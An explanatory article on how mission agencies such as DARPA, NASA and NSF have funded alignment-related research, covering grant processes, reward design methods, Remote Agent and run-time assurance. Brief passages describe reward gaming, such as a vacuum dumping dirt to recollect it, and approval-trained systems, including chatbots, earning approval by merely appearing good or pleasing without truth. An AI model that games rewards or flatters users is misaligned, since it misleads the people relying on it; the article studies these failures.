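# Government mission agencies as funders of AI alignment research

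## What mission agencies are and how they pay for research

A mission agency is a government body that funds research to serve a practical task of its own, such as defending a country or flying spacecraft. Mission agencies, many of them American, have for years funded research on making AI systems pursue what people intend and remain correctable. This work now belongs to the field of AI alignment, though the agencies rarely funded it under that name. A space agency needs a rover that will not drive off a ledge while out of radio contact, and an army needs soldiers who know when to distrust a machine. Researchers funded to work on such problems often end up studying the same things as people who worry about far more general AI.

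NASA runs the American civil space programme. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) looks for new military technology on behalf of the Department of Defense, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence services. The army, navy and air force also have their own research offices, which support a good deal of university science.

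DARPA is the model for other mission agencies, including IARPA. The United States set it up in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet Sputnik satellite. It has no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, about 100 officials oversaw a $3.5 billion budget in fiscal 2021, and outside organizations did nearly all of the research, with companies doing 62% and universities 18% in fiscal 2020.

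A science agency funds research for its own sake. In the United States, Congress founded the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to promote the progress of science. The same line of the statute also mentions health, prosperity and the national defence, so the division between science agencies and mission agencies was never quite clear.

NSF belongs in the comparison because many of the people who do this work depend on it. By its own account, NSF provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at colleges and universities, and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) lists computer science and mathematics among the fields where its funding matters most. A professor may well hold an NSF grant and a navy grant in the same year. NSF is also the closest thing to a baseline. If the military pays heavily for a topic and NSF hardly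 at all, the military's mission is a plausible reason. If neither funds it, the reason is probably something else, perhaps what researchers choose to propose.

### The peer-reviewed grant

A grant funds research that the recipient has proposed, and the government gets reports and publications in return. Under a contract, the agency buys work it has specified, and the contractor must provide deliverables such as software or test results. NSF funds research mainly through grants and DARPA mainly through contracts.

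A grant starts with a call for proposals, a published document in which an agency sets out what research it will pay for and on what terms. NSF staff write the call, so they make the first choice of subject, but they usually keep it broad. In August 2026, NSF released 12 calls that together offered more than $1.5 billion for foundational research. Some calls are narrower, such as NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent. The researcher chooses the question and the method within the limits of the call.

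NSF gives applicants at least 90 days to write a proposal. A programme officer, who is a scientist on the staff or on loan from a university, then sends it to outside experts. They judge its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", meaning its possible benefit to society, in separate written reviews, as a panel, or both. The officer considers their scores along with the rest of the portfolio, whether a risky idea might pay off, and whether a new field needs building up, then makes a recommendation, which a division director approves or rejects. The final step is with a grants officer, the only person who can commit the agency's money. NSF tries to answer within six months, and researchers submit on average 2.3 proposals for every award they win.

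After that, the agency mostly leaves the researcher alone. The researcher submits an annual report and can usually pursue a better question if one comes up in the second year.

Reviewers have been losing influence over which proposals NSF funds. NSF used to ask for at least three reviews of each proposal. *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), an NSF staff memo written after a 43-day government shutdown, cut the minimum to two. It also lets a staff member's review count as one of the two when an outside reviewer fails to deliver, and lets officers recommend an award without a panel discussion. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a larger change, which would give political appointees final approval over grants and let agencies end active grants whenever their priorities change. Grants would then be about as easy to stop as DARPA projects. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking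 Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reported in November that NSF had planned to follow the proposal but dropped the plan for now.

### The DARPA-style programme

The central figure at DARPA is the programme manager, who designs a research programme, picks the teams and can redirect or stop their work. (Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, calls this person a programme director.) On its *Program Managers* page, DARPA traces every one of its successes to a manager's idea. The page is promotional, but the Congressional Research Service describes the job similarly. NSF's officers generally inherit their programmes and choose projects mainly by the panel's rankings, whereas DARPA's managers create new programmes and don't have to consult peer reviewers. They do need approval from their office director and the agency's director. Most stay three to five years.

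DARPA chooses the research question before any outside team writes a proposal. Researchers still have some influence at that stage, because DARPA's managers go to workshops to find out what is possible. The armed services also bring their own needs.

DARPA's call for proposals *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) argues that machine learning from data alone is too brittle for military use. It asks for hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic that engineers can check. It also argues that industry's race to build ever larger models is unsustainable and does little for soldiers who have little data and no access to a data centre. The race has continued, but the point about soldiers was fair. The call also sets the final test in advance. A machine must scout a crowded city and report who and what is there, with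 no human help beyond a soldier marking the area.

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas:

- algorithms, where several teams would compete with rival designs;
- specification and assurance, where one or two teams would look for ways to establish that the algorithms behave as specified, and to measure the risk where they could not;
- platforms, where one or two teams would supply the machine and the practice missions;
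- evaluation, where a single team would act as a "red team" and attack the others' safety claims.

DARPA refused bids that combined evaluation with any development work. Teams had less than eight weeks from the call to the deadline. The programme would run for four years in three phases, each ending with a demonstration, and would move from simulation to live exercises on military sites. DARPA also published targets of a tenfold improvement on existing systems and a performance loss below 5% when the evaluator changed the scene. It warned that it might use these targets to decide whether to continue funding. Teams had to give it monthly and quarterly progress reports, monthly accounts and their source code.

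DARPA offered contracts, cooperative agreements (in effect grants with close government involvement) and "other transactions", but no ordinary grants. Other transactions are deals outside the normal purchasing rules. Congress first allowed DARPA to make them in 1989, and they help it reach companies that will not accept those rules.

A team in such a programme chooses little besides its method. The programme manager chooses the question, and the evaluator, whose job includes refining the metrics, has some say in what counts as an answer.

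Cancellation is a normal part of the system, and a manager who thinks an idea is failing can end the project and move the money. Sometimes the director makes the decision. One former director killed a plan for a "mechanical elephant", meant to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam, before Congress could notice it, and called it a "damn fool" project. Congress can also intervene. In 2003 it restricted spending on Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme to mine a vast database for signs of terrorism, after critics attacked the programme as a threat to privacy.

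Alignment research on some of the deeper questions about what a machine should pursue cannot produce a demonstration within eighteen months, so it fits badly into a scheme like ANSR. Grants suit it better. But a programme like ANSR can pay for a red team and for trials on real vehicles, and an ordinary grant can seldom cover either.

Some funders combine both approaches. The military research offices give many grants to professors, much as NSF does, but their officers choose projects with defence in mind. NSF is moving towards DARPA's approach. In September 2026, the official performing the duties of NSF's director promised two kinds of funding call in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026). Scientists set the question in "investigator-driven" calls, while in "NSF-directed" calls the agency names a goal, sometimes one that serves a national mission, and may pay as teams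 reach milestones. Stone wrote that NSF would specify the objective but never the method, which is close to what DARPA already does.

### Reward design, safe autonomy and oversight

Three strands of agency-funded work bear most directly on alignment.

Reward design means choosing or learning the signal used to score how well a learning system is doing. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for every gram of dirt it picks up may learn to empty its bin onto the carpet and pick up the same dirt again. When a machine can score highly without doing what its owner wanted, researchers call the fault reward misspecification.

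Safe autonomy covers methods for keeping a self-directing machine within safe limits. In one method, called run-time assurance, a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted controller before the untrusted one becomes unsafe. Many cars have a similar safeguard, braking by themselves when the gap to the vehicle in front closes too fast, whatever the driver is doing. Assurance more broadly means evidence that a system will behave safely. It can come from testing, monitoring, or formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property.

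Oversight is how people understand, check and correct an AI system. For example, a hospital might use software that marks possible tumours on X-rays for a doctor to review. The doctor adds nothing if she accepts every mark, and the hospital has wasted its money on the software if she rejects them all. Oversight researchers study what would help her tell correct marks from incorrect ones.

An agency's mission affects how it frames safety research. In *Assured Autonomy* (2017), DARPA asked for "continual assurance" of machines that learn, meaning evidence of safety that engineers gather during design and keep checking and updating while the machine is in use. Most alignment researchers would welcome that. But the programme's web page also lists heavy operator involvement among the things holding autonomous systems back, because it limits the military gain. DARPA thus treated the operator at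 least partly as a drawback, whereas someone who fears losing control of AI would see an attentive operator as a safeguard. In the ANSR call, DARPA staff similarly complained that a backup controller that takes over too often keeps the machine safe but spoils the mission. Much of the mathematics is the same on either view, but the difference matters when the safest thing a machine can do is stop and ask its operator.

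### Why the money is hard to identify

A search that uses the terms of a single year or a single community will miss much of the alignment research that mission agencies fund. DARPA's summary of Assured Autonomy refers to "learning-enabled cyber-physical systems", meaning machines that contain learning software, and does not use the word "alignment". The title of a later programme, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), does not include the words "AI safety" either. Vocabulary also changes from year to year. NSF now has a page called *Super Intelligence*, where it describes itself as a major federal funder of "SI research".

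A keyword search can also overcount safety research. Once an agency advertises money for safety, researchers have a reason to describe their existing work as safety research, and the search will include it.

Even when a search finds the right award, the public record of the grant or contract usually gives only a title, an abstract, a recipient and a sum. If one of four projects under the award is relevant, the record seldom shows how much of the money went to it. The agencies don't reliably keep an overview of their own funding either. The National Science Board (2026), which oversees NSF together with its director, said that one improvement NSF needs is to document how it builds its portfolio above the level of single programmes. DARPA once had to send Congress a strategic plan every two years, linking its programmes to long-term goals, but Congress dropped the requirement in 2015. About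 a quarter of DARPA's managers leave each year, and critics have complained that the agency loses track of what it has already tried.

Anyone who wants to know what these agencies paid for therefore has to combine several kinds of record.

| Kind of record | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Funding acknowledgements in papers | Which agency supported a particular result | The sum, and whether the agency asked for the topic |
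| Tests on spacecraft, aircraft and vehicles | Whether a method works outside the laboratory | Ideas that never reached a test |
| Controlled experiments on oversight | Whether an aid helps people catch a machine's mistakes | How trained staff behave after months on the job |
| Calls for proposals | What an agency wanted, in its own words | What it went on to fund |
| Budgets | The scale of spending on AI and its direction | The share that goes to safety |
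| Counts of grants by subject | How awards divide among topics | Work under other names, and most contracts |
| Studies of funders' effects | Whether money changes what scientists work on | Whether the same holds for alignment |

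## Funding acknowledgements in papers on reward design

Most research papers end with a short note acknowledging their funders. These notes link specific ideas to the funders that supported them, even when the field went by a different name. When authors worked at an agency's own laboratory, their listed affiliation gives similar information. Acknowledgements and affiliations connect NASA, DARPA, NSF and the research offices of the air force and navy to several ideas about rewards that alignment researchers still use.

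The ideas come from reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy.

### NASA and the difference reward

In the late 1990s David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked at NASA Ames, a research centre in California, on large groups of learning machines with little or no central control. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), each machine learns from a private reward, and someone outside the group supplies a score for how well the whole group does. The designer has to choose the private rewards so that the group's score rises when every machine pursues its own. The paper's list of possible uses begins with fleets of communication satellites and planetary exploration vehicles, and also includes air traffic, power grids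 and chemical plants.

A space agency has practical reasons to want this research. In *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration*, Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014) describe someone steering a Mars rover by joystick, who sees the ground change and turns the rover six minutes too late to save it. A rover therefore has to make many of its own decisions. They also argue for sending several simple rovers instead of one expensive one, since the others can carry on if one finds an "unpredicted and creative way to fail". But the rovers then have to divide the work among themselves over poor radio links, and adjust if some of them break down.

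The two obvious ways to reward a team of rovers both cause problems. If NASA rewards each rover for the rocks it photographs, the rovers may all crowd around the best rock. If it gives every rover the team's total reward, a rover in a team of 100 may contribute only about 1% of the reward it learns from. That rover might learn to sit still because its reward went up while it was sitting still and the others did well.

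The difference reward avoids both problems:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here G is the team's score, z is everything the team did, and "z without i" is z with rover i's contribution removed. Each rover's reward is the amount the team's score would fall without it. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, called an early version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

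Suppose two rovers land near two targets, one worth 10 and the other worth 6, and a second photograph of the same target adds nothing. If each rover earns the value of its own target, both go to the one worth 10, and the team gets 10. With difference rewards, the second rover to reach that target earns 10 − 10 = 0, because the team would have had the photograph anyway. At the other target it earns 16 − 10 = 6, so it goes there, and the team gets 16. The first rover still earns 16 − 6 = 10 and has no reason to move.

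| Where the rovers go | Team's score | Reward for own target | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both to the target worth 10 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| One to each target | 16 | 10 and 6 | 16 and 16 | 10 and 6 |
| Both to the target worth 6 | 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

When both rovers are at the same target, they earn nothing and might both leave at once. A little randomness in what they try is normally enough to break the tie. The team reward also favours splitting up in this small example, and its weakness shows only in larger teams.

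The method works because rover i cannot affect the subtracted term, so any change in its behaviour moves Dᵢ and G by the same amount. Wolpert and his co-authors called rewards with this kind of agreement "factored". A private reward g is factored if, for any two situations z and z′ that differ only in what rover i does, g(z) ≥ g(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′). Agogino and Tumer's 2004 paper, *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, also described such private goals as "aligned" with the global one. So researchers at a NASA centre were already using the word with an exact definition, though for a narrower problem than it usually refers to now. The subtraction also speeds up learning by removing much of the noise from the other rovers.

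Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on a puzzle about a bar. Each week, 168 simulated customers each choose one of seven nights, and the bar is at its best when six of them come. Dividing each night's reward equally among the people who came made the results worse over time. In a typical run, the average score after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with equal shares, 6.01 with the team reward and 13.05 with the difference reward. The customers with difference rewards had settled into groups of six on six of the nights, with the other 132 on the seventh, which is the arrangement that gives the best score. The team reward eventually reached the best score too, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward.

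Agogino and Tumer then tested simulated rovers, each with a small neural network that turned eight sensor readings into a movement. Only the closest observation of each target counted towards the team's score. Ten rovers rewarded for their own observations soon learned to drive towards targets, then stopped improving. Ten rovers given the team reward learned slowly but eventually overtook them. Rovers with difference rewards beat both groups by a wide margin. Agogino and Tumer calculated that they did up to 600% better than rovers with the team reward. They also did best in a harder test with thirty rovers and targets in new places every time.

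A real rover may not see all its teammates, so two rovers on opposite sides of a rock could both take credit for it. Yliniemi and colleagues shortened the range at which simulated rovers could detect each other and found that difference rewards still worked well, while teams that learned from the team reward did much worse. They also mapped where each reward was aligned with the team's interest. In one layout, an empty stretch separated a valuable target from a cluster of small ones. Rewarding a rover for its own observations penalised it for crossing the gap, even though the team needed a rover to cross, whereas difference rewards left a route across without that penalty.

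The evidence that NASA supported this work is in the authors' addresses, but people at a government laboratory often work for someone else. In 1999 Tumer's address also included a company, Caelum Research, and in 2014 Adrian Agogino was working at Ames as an employee of the University of California, Santa Cruz. Still, Ames hosted the research for years and the examples come directly from NASA's own work, so it's reasonable to think the agency wanted it.

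The mission also gave the researchers a score they trusted, such as the amount of scientific information, so their problem was getting many machines to work toward it. The difference reward does not correct a bad score. If the software that values photographs mistakes shadows for interesting rocks, a well-coordinated team will photograph as many shadows as possible.

The idea is still in use. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses the 2004 rover problem as one of its tests. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies a similar idea to two language models, one that writes out reasoning and one that gives the final answer. Each model gets credit for how much the result changes when it is removed.

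### Reward shaping and learning from demonstrations

A single machine can be hard to train too, especially if it receives no reward until the end of a long task. Designers often add small bonuses along the way, which is called reward shaping, but the machine may then pursue the bonuses instead of the task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a machine learning to ride a bicycle to a destination. If it gets a bonus for staying upright, it may learn to ride in circles. A robot footballer with a bonus for reaching the ball may likewise learn to prioritize touching the ball over scoring.

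In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s (every situation the machine can be in) a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the cyclist this could be the distance to the destination with a minus sign in front. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Setting γ to 1 for simplicity, a cyclist who rides from 100 metres away to 90 metres away earns 10 points, and loses them by riding back. Circles earn nothing. When the machine adds up all its bonuses over a long ride, with the discount included, everything cancels except a constant that depends on where it started. The bonuses can speed up learning, but they can't change which policy is best. A robot vacuum cleaner with a bonus of this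 kind would lose as much by tipping its dirt onto the carpet as it gained by picking it up again.

Shaping still assumes that the designer can write down the underlying reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the reverse problem, in which the machine observes good behaviour and works out what reward that behaviour would maximise. Many rewards always fit, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour scores equally. The work on shaping adds another difficulty, because two rewards that differ only by a potential-based bonus lead to the same best behaviour and so cannot be distinguished by watching an ideal performer.

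Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to learn from an expert without determining which reward is correct. In their main example, a driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently say how much weight each factor should get.

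They assumed that the expert's reward has the form R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of features of the situation, such as whether the car has just hit another one, and w is an unknown list of weights. For any policy π, let μ(π) be the average total of each feature that the policy accumulates, with later moments counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is then w · μ(π). If the learner's totals are within a small distance ε of the expert's, its reward is also within ε of the expert's, for any weights of limited size. The learner can therefore aim to match the totals:

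1. It estimates the expert's feature totals from demonstrations and starts with a random policy.
2. It looks for the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of every policy found so far.
3. It trains a new policy to do as well as possible under those weights.
4. It repeats the search and the training until no choice of weights puts the expert more than ε ahead.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the process ends after a limited number of rounds. They also showed that, with k features, m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the learner to match the expert to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This number depends on how many features matter, not on how many situations the machine might meet, which makes learning from a short demonstration plausible.

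Abbeel and Ng then drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions above all and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The learner picked up all five. In the nasty style, the demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learner about 13%. A method that learns from people learns bad aims as readily as good ones. A person also still had to look through the learned policies and choose one. Abbeel and Ng noted that their method may not recover the expert's true reward, so the learner may match the expert on the listed features and still go wrong on something the list omits.

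DARPA helped fund Abbeel and Ng's paper, which presents one of the best-known methods of learning what people want. Their acknowledgements thank "the Department of the Interior/DARPA" and give a contract number, but don't name a programme or purpose. The paper is about driving, and DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles the same year, but the contract number is not evidence that the two were connected.

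### Learning from approval

Some tasks are too hard for most people to demonstrate, but they can still judge how well the task is done. Many people who can't fly a helicopter can tell when one is flying badly, for example. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents a system for such tasks called TAMER. A person watches the machine and presses one key to approve of what it has just done or another to disapprove, and this feedback is the machine's only reward.

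TAMER uses the trainer's key presses to train a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up the rewards it expects in future, but TAMER uses only the predicted approval of the next action, assuming the trainer has already thought about the consequences. When the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, since the trainer may have looked away.

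Fast tasks need one more step because the machine may take several further actions before a person reacts. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds, and divided the credit among the earlier actions according to how likely each was to be the one the trainer meant.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game, their agents were clearing about 66 lines per game, while the best of the other learning methods in the comparison had reached five and most had not begun to improve. Some of those methods later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Another 19 people taught a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb out of a valley. Trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as those with one.

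The trainer's judgement limits how well a machine can learn through TAMER. Knox and Stone noted that TAMER might need changes for tasks where the machine's behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late. Alignment researchers now worry a great deal about such cases, because a machine that learns from approval may earn that approval by only appearing to behave well.

Knox and Stone acknowledge an NSF Graduate Research Fellowship and a DARPA programme called Bootstrap Learning. The NSF fellowship mainly supported a person, since it goes to a promising student who can change subject. The DARPA programme's name fits a paper about teaching machines, and its manager may well have wanted such work, but the name alone isn't enough to establish that.

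The army's interest in the method is easier to establish because its own engineers worked on a successor, which is stronger evidence of interest than an acknowledgement in a paper. Machine Design, an engineering magazine, reported that engineers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin were working on this successor, Deep TAMER, which used deep neural networks so that a person could train a machine on much more complicated inputs.

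### Rewards that the machine treats as uncertain

The Berkeley work of 2016 and 2017 is closer to what people now mean by alignment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2016) described a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot does best by finding out what the person wants and then helping to achieve it.

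Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as an expert who acts as if nobody were watching. The Berkeley researchers proved that this can be the wrong way to teach. Suppose someone is showing a robot where to look for mushrooms. If she acts as if she were alone, she walks to the best spot and stays there, and the robot learns about only that spot. If she knows the robot is learning, she does better to show it the second-best spot too, even though this takes her longer. In the solution to the game, the person may therefore teach deliberately and the robot may learn actively. The researchers also showed how to reduce the game to a problem with a single decision-maker who sees only part of the situation, which computer scientists already had methods for, and gave an approximate way to solve it.

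The theory depends on an accurate model of how people behave. A robot with a poor model could misread a person's actions and become confident about the wrong reward. But a robot that starts out uncertain about the goal has something to gain from watching the person and asking questions.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges government support from DARPA's SIMPLEX programme, a contract with DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, and an NSF fellowship for Dylan Hadfield-Menell. It also acknowledges the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, which works on self-driving cars; the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology; and Berkeley's own Center for Human-Compatible AI. SIMPLEX stood for "Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery". Judging by the name, DARPA set it up to help scientists understand complicated subjects, and value alignment was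 at most a side interest, so anyone searching DARPA's programmes for work on human values would probably have skipped it.

A year later, much the same group took up the case in which a designer does write down a reward but fails to foresee everything. Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Abbeel and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the machine should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In symbols, with w for the true reward and w̃ for the written one,

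P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) × P(w)

The machine starts with a range of possible true rewards and a prior probability P(w) for each. It then estimates how likely a designer with each true reward would have been to write w̃ for the situations the designer had in mind. Designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those situations, so the machine assigns more probability to true rewards under which w̃ would have worked well there. It learns little about anything that didn't come up in those situations.

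In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer never thought about lava, so the written reward gives no useful guidance about it. A robot that takes the reward literally may go straight across the lava. A robot using inverse reward design is uncertain whether lava is harmless or disastrous, so if it is cautious, it goes around. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that the method reduced bad behaviour from misspecified rewards in the experiments.

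The approach works only if the machine's set of possible rewards includes the true one, or something close to it, and if the machine is given the situations the designer had in mind. A robot that treats everything new as dangerous will also be of little use on an unexplored planet, where nearly everything is new. The mathematics doesn't determine how cautious the robot should be, so people have to decide.

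*Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges support from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, an NSF fellowship, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of research on AI risk. The air force may have been interested because its drones can face conditions that nobody planned for, and the charities because they worry about far more capable systems whose goals are slightly wrong. The same mathematics applies to both problems, and the acknowledgement does not show who had the stronger interest.

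There is more government money in the follow-up, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), which builds on the same idea with a system that looks for situations where the current reward would fail and shows them to the designer early. The acknowledgements list support from the air force office, the Office of Naval Research's young investigator programme, and NSF's National Robotics Initiative, but no charities. By then, fairly ordinary government robotics grants were funding at least one line of alignment research.

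### Learning from human preferences at companies

In the same year as *Inverse Reward Design*, researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published a method of learning rewards from human preferences. This time the companies funded the work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the method as three processes that run side by side. The machine acts according to its current policy and learns from its current estimate of the reward. The system picks pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and asks people which they prefer. It also adjusts the estimated reward to fit their answers.

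The estimate comes from a simple model of choice. If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the system predicts for the two clips, it takes the probability that a person prefers the first to be

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

With funding from DARPA and NSF, TAMER fitted a model to human approval eight years before the companies' method. TAMER relied on a person to weigh the long-term effects of each action, whereas the companies' method used the learned reward to train a policy that could plan further ahead. People only had to compare clips occasionally. When they often chose a clip that the model had scored lower, training raised that clip's score relative to the other.

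OpenAI later applied the approach to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips, and used it to train ChatGPT, released in 2022. Other companies adopted similar methods, which have commercial appeal because customers pay for answers they like. But an answer can please people without being true, so this old weakness of training on approval now affects products with a vast number of users.

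The work was therefore less neatly divided between agencies and companies than it might appear. Public money supported early work on learning what people want, and companies turned one version into a standard tool once it had a market. Companies had less obvious reason to fund research on teams of rovers that can't communicate with each other. This funding pattern doesn't prove that the company researchers needed the earlier agency-funded work, because acknowledgements list a paper's funders, not the papers that influenced it.

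### How much acknowledgements can prove

None of these acknowledgements gives an amount. *Inverse Reward Design* had five supporters, and the air force might have paid for most of the project or for a few months of one researcher's time. Adding up the grants would not help much, because a single grant often supports many papers. Only part of the SIMPLEX award, for example, should count as spending on alignment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists both SIMPLEX and a contract with the Defense Sciences Office, but does not make clear whether these were two awards or one award mentioned twice.

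Acknowledgements also don't show whether the funder asked for the idea. Even a DARPA credit doesn't settle this, as SIMPLEX shows, although DARPA normally chooses the question before it chooses the researchers. Professors have some freedom to pursue ideas loosely related to the work they promised, and they have to report publications to their funders, which gives them a reason to credit a grant even when the connection is slight. If the credit is for an NSF fellowship, NSF may never have seen a description of the project.

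An award's abstract or a programme's call for proposals would be better evidence if it described the idea before the paper appeared. Some publication lists, such as Peter Stone's, let readers sort papers by funding source and see what else came out of the same programme. If a programme produced a dozen papers on teaching machines, its manager was probably interested in the subject, whereas a single paper probably reflects the professor's interest.

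Starting from famous papers also biases the sample, because it captures some of the successes that agencies helped to pay for but leaves out rejected proposals and unsuccessful projects. A handful of well-known papers with air force credits could have come from a large air force effort on reward design or from a small one that got lucky.

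## Tests on spacecraft, aircraft and vehicles

Agencies also build and test autonomous machines. These tests leave a record of failures as well as successes, while the acknowledgements in well-known papers seldom mention failures. Most of the tests here concern safe autonomy, and most come from NASA, the air force and DARPA.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA handed control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 to a computer program called Remote Agent. NASA Ames had written it with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. Ground controllers gave Remote Agent goals instead of the detailed lists of commands they normally sent a spacecraft. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the program's three parts. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive carried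 out the schedule by commanding the spacecraft's systems, and a program called Livingstone diagnosed failures and suggested repairs.

NASA launched Deep Space 1 to test new technology, and Remote Agent was one of 12 experiments on board. The engineers included a single command to switch Remote Agent off in case it misbehaved. Either ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could send it.

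Two years before the flight, a group at Ames had examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which events could happen in a simplified copy of the software. An ordinary test covers one order at a time, so it can miss a fault that appears only when two tasks interrupt each other at the wrong moment. The group spent about 12 person-weeks turning some 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, which the checker could search in seconds.

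The check found five errors, four of them caused by tasks interrupting each other. The programmers agreed that testing would probably have missed them. One was in a task that monitored the spacecraft for inconsistencies. The task checked for changes and, if there were none, went to sleep until the next change woke it. If something changed after the task had checked but before it was asleep, it missed the wake-up signal. The group suggested having the task check and go to sleep in a single step that no other task could interrupt.

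Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May and worked well until the next morning. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reported that it then failed to turn off the ion engine. By then it had met 70% of its objectives. Two tasks in the executive were waiting for each other. One had checked for a signal and found none, then missed the signal that arrived just before the task went to sleep. This was the same mistake as in 1997, but in a different part of the executive, which the programmers had written after the group finished its check.

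The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours on JPL's flight test system. Nicola Muscettola of NASA Ames told McHale, a trade journalist, that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. The engineers found the cause within a day and wrote a fix. The mission's managers chose not to send the fix to the spacecraft, because nobody had tested it enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur. That Friday, Remote Agent flew the spacecraft for another six hours and met the remaining objectives.

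The Ames group then spent a weekend trying to find the fault without help from the people who had already found it. Some of the group picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and the others built a model of them without knowing where the suspected error was. The model checker found the deadlock on the Sunday. The group did have some hints, because it knew roughly which programs had failed to communicate and several members recognized the pattern from 1997. However, the earlier check had found the same kind of error without any hints.

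Checking the new code before launch would therefore probably have caught the fault. But the group had set out to evaluate model checking, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and it didn't have the staff to examine everything. Its evidence covered only the code it had examined, and the programmers had since added more.

Remote Agent did not lead to a series of similar missions. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, a talk at Google, Garret (2012) called it "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster". He said that thirteen years after the flight, no other interplanetary spacecraft had flown under fully autonomous control.

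### Run-time assurance

Deep Space 1's off switch protected the spacecraft even though nobody had proved that Remote Agent was free of faults. Run-time assurance makes this kind of switch automatic. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions. A typical one works like this:

1. A controller that engineers do not fully trust, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
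2. A monitor works out whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it could not, the monitor gives control to the backup, which engineers have verified.
5. The first controller gets control back once the machine is within safe limits again, or once it has met some further condition.

The switching rule is the difficult part, because failure can become unavoidable before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

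Engineers therefore define two sets of states. The larger set contains every state in which the machine has not broken a safety rule. The smaller set, S, contains the states from which the backup can keep the machine from ever breaking one. In symbols, if the machine's state x(t₀) is in S when the backup takes over, x(t) is in S at every later time t. Suppose a car's brakes slow it at a constant rate a. If the car is a distance d from the wall and travelling towards it at speed v, it is in S when v² ≤ 2ad. The monitor has to act before the car leaves S.

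An aircraft taxiing along a runway is a simpler case. Suppose the edge of the runway is 10 metres from the centre line, the aircraft can drift sideways at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the backup needs 2 seconds to stop the drift. The aircraft could drift another 1.5 × 2 = 3 metres in that time, so the backup must take over by the time the aircraft is 10 − 3 = 7 metres from the centre line.

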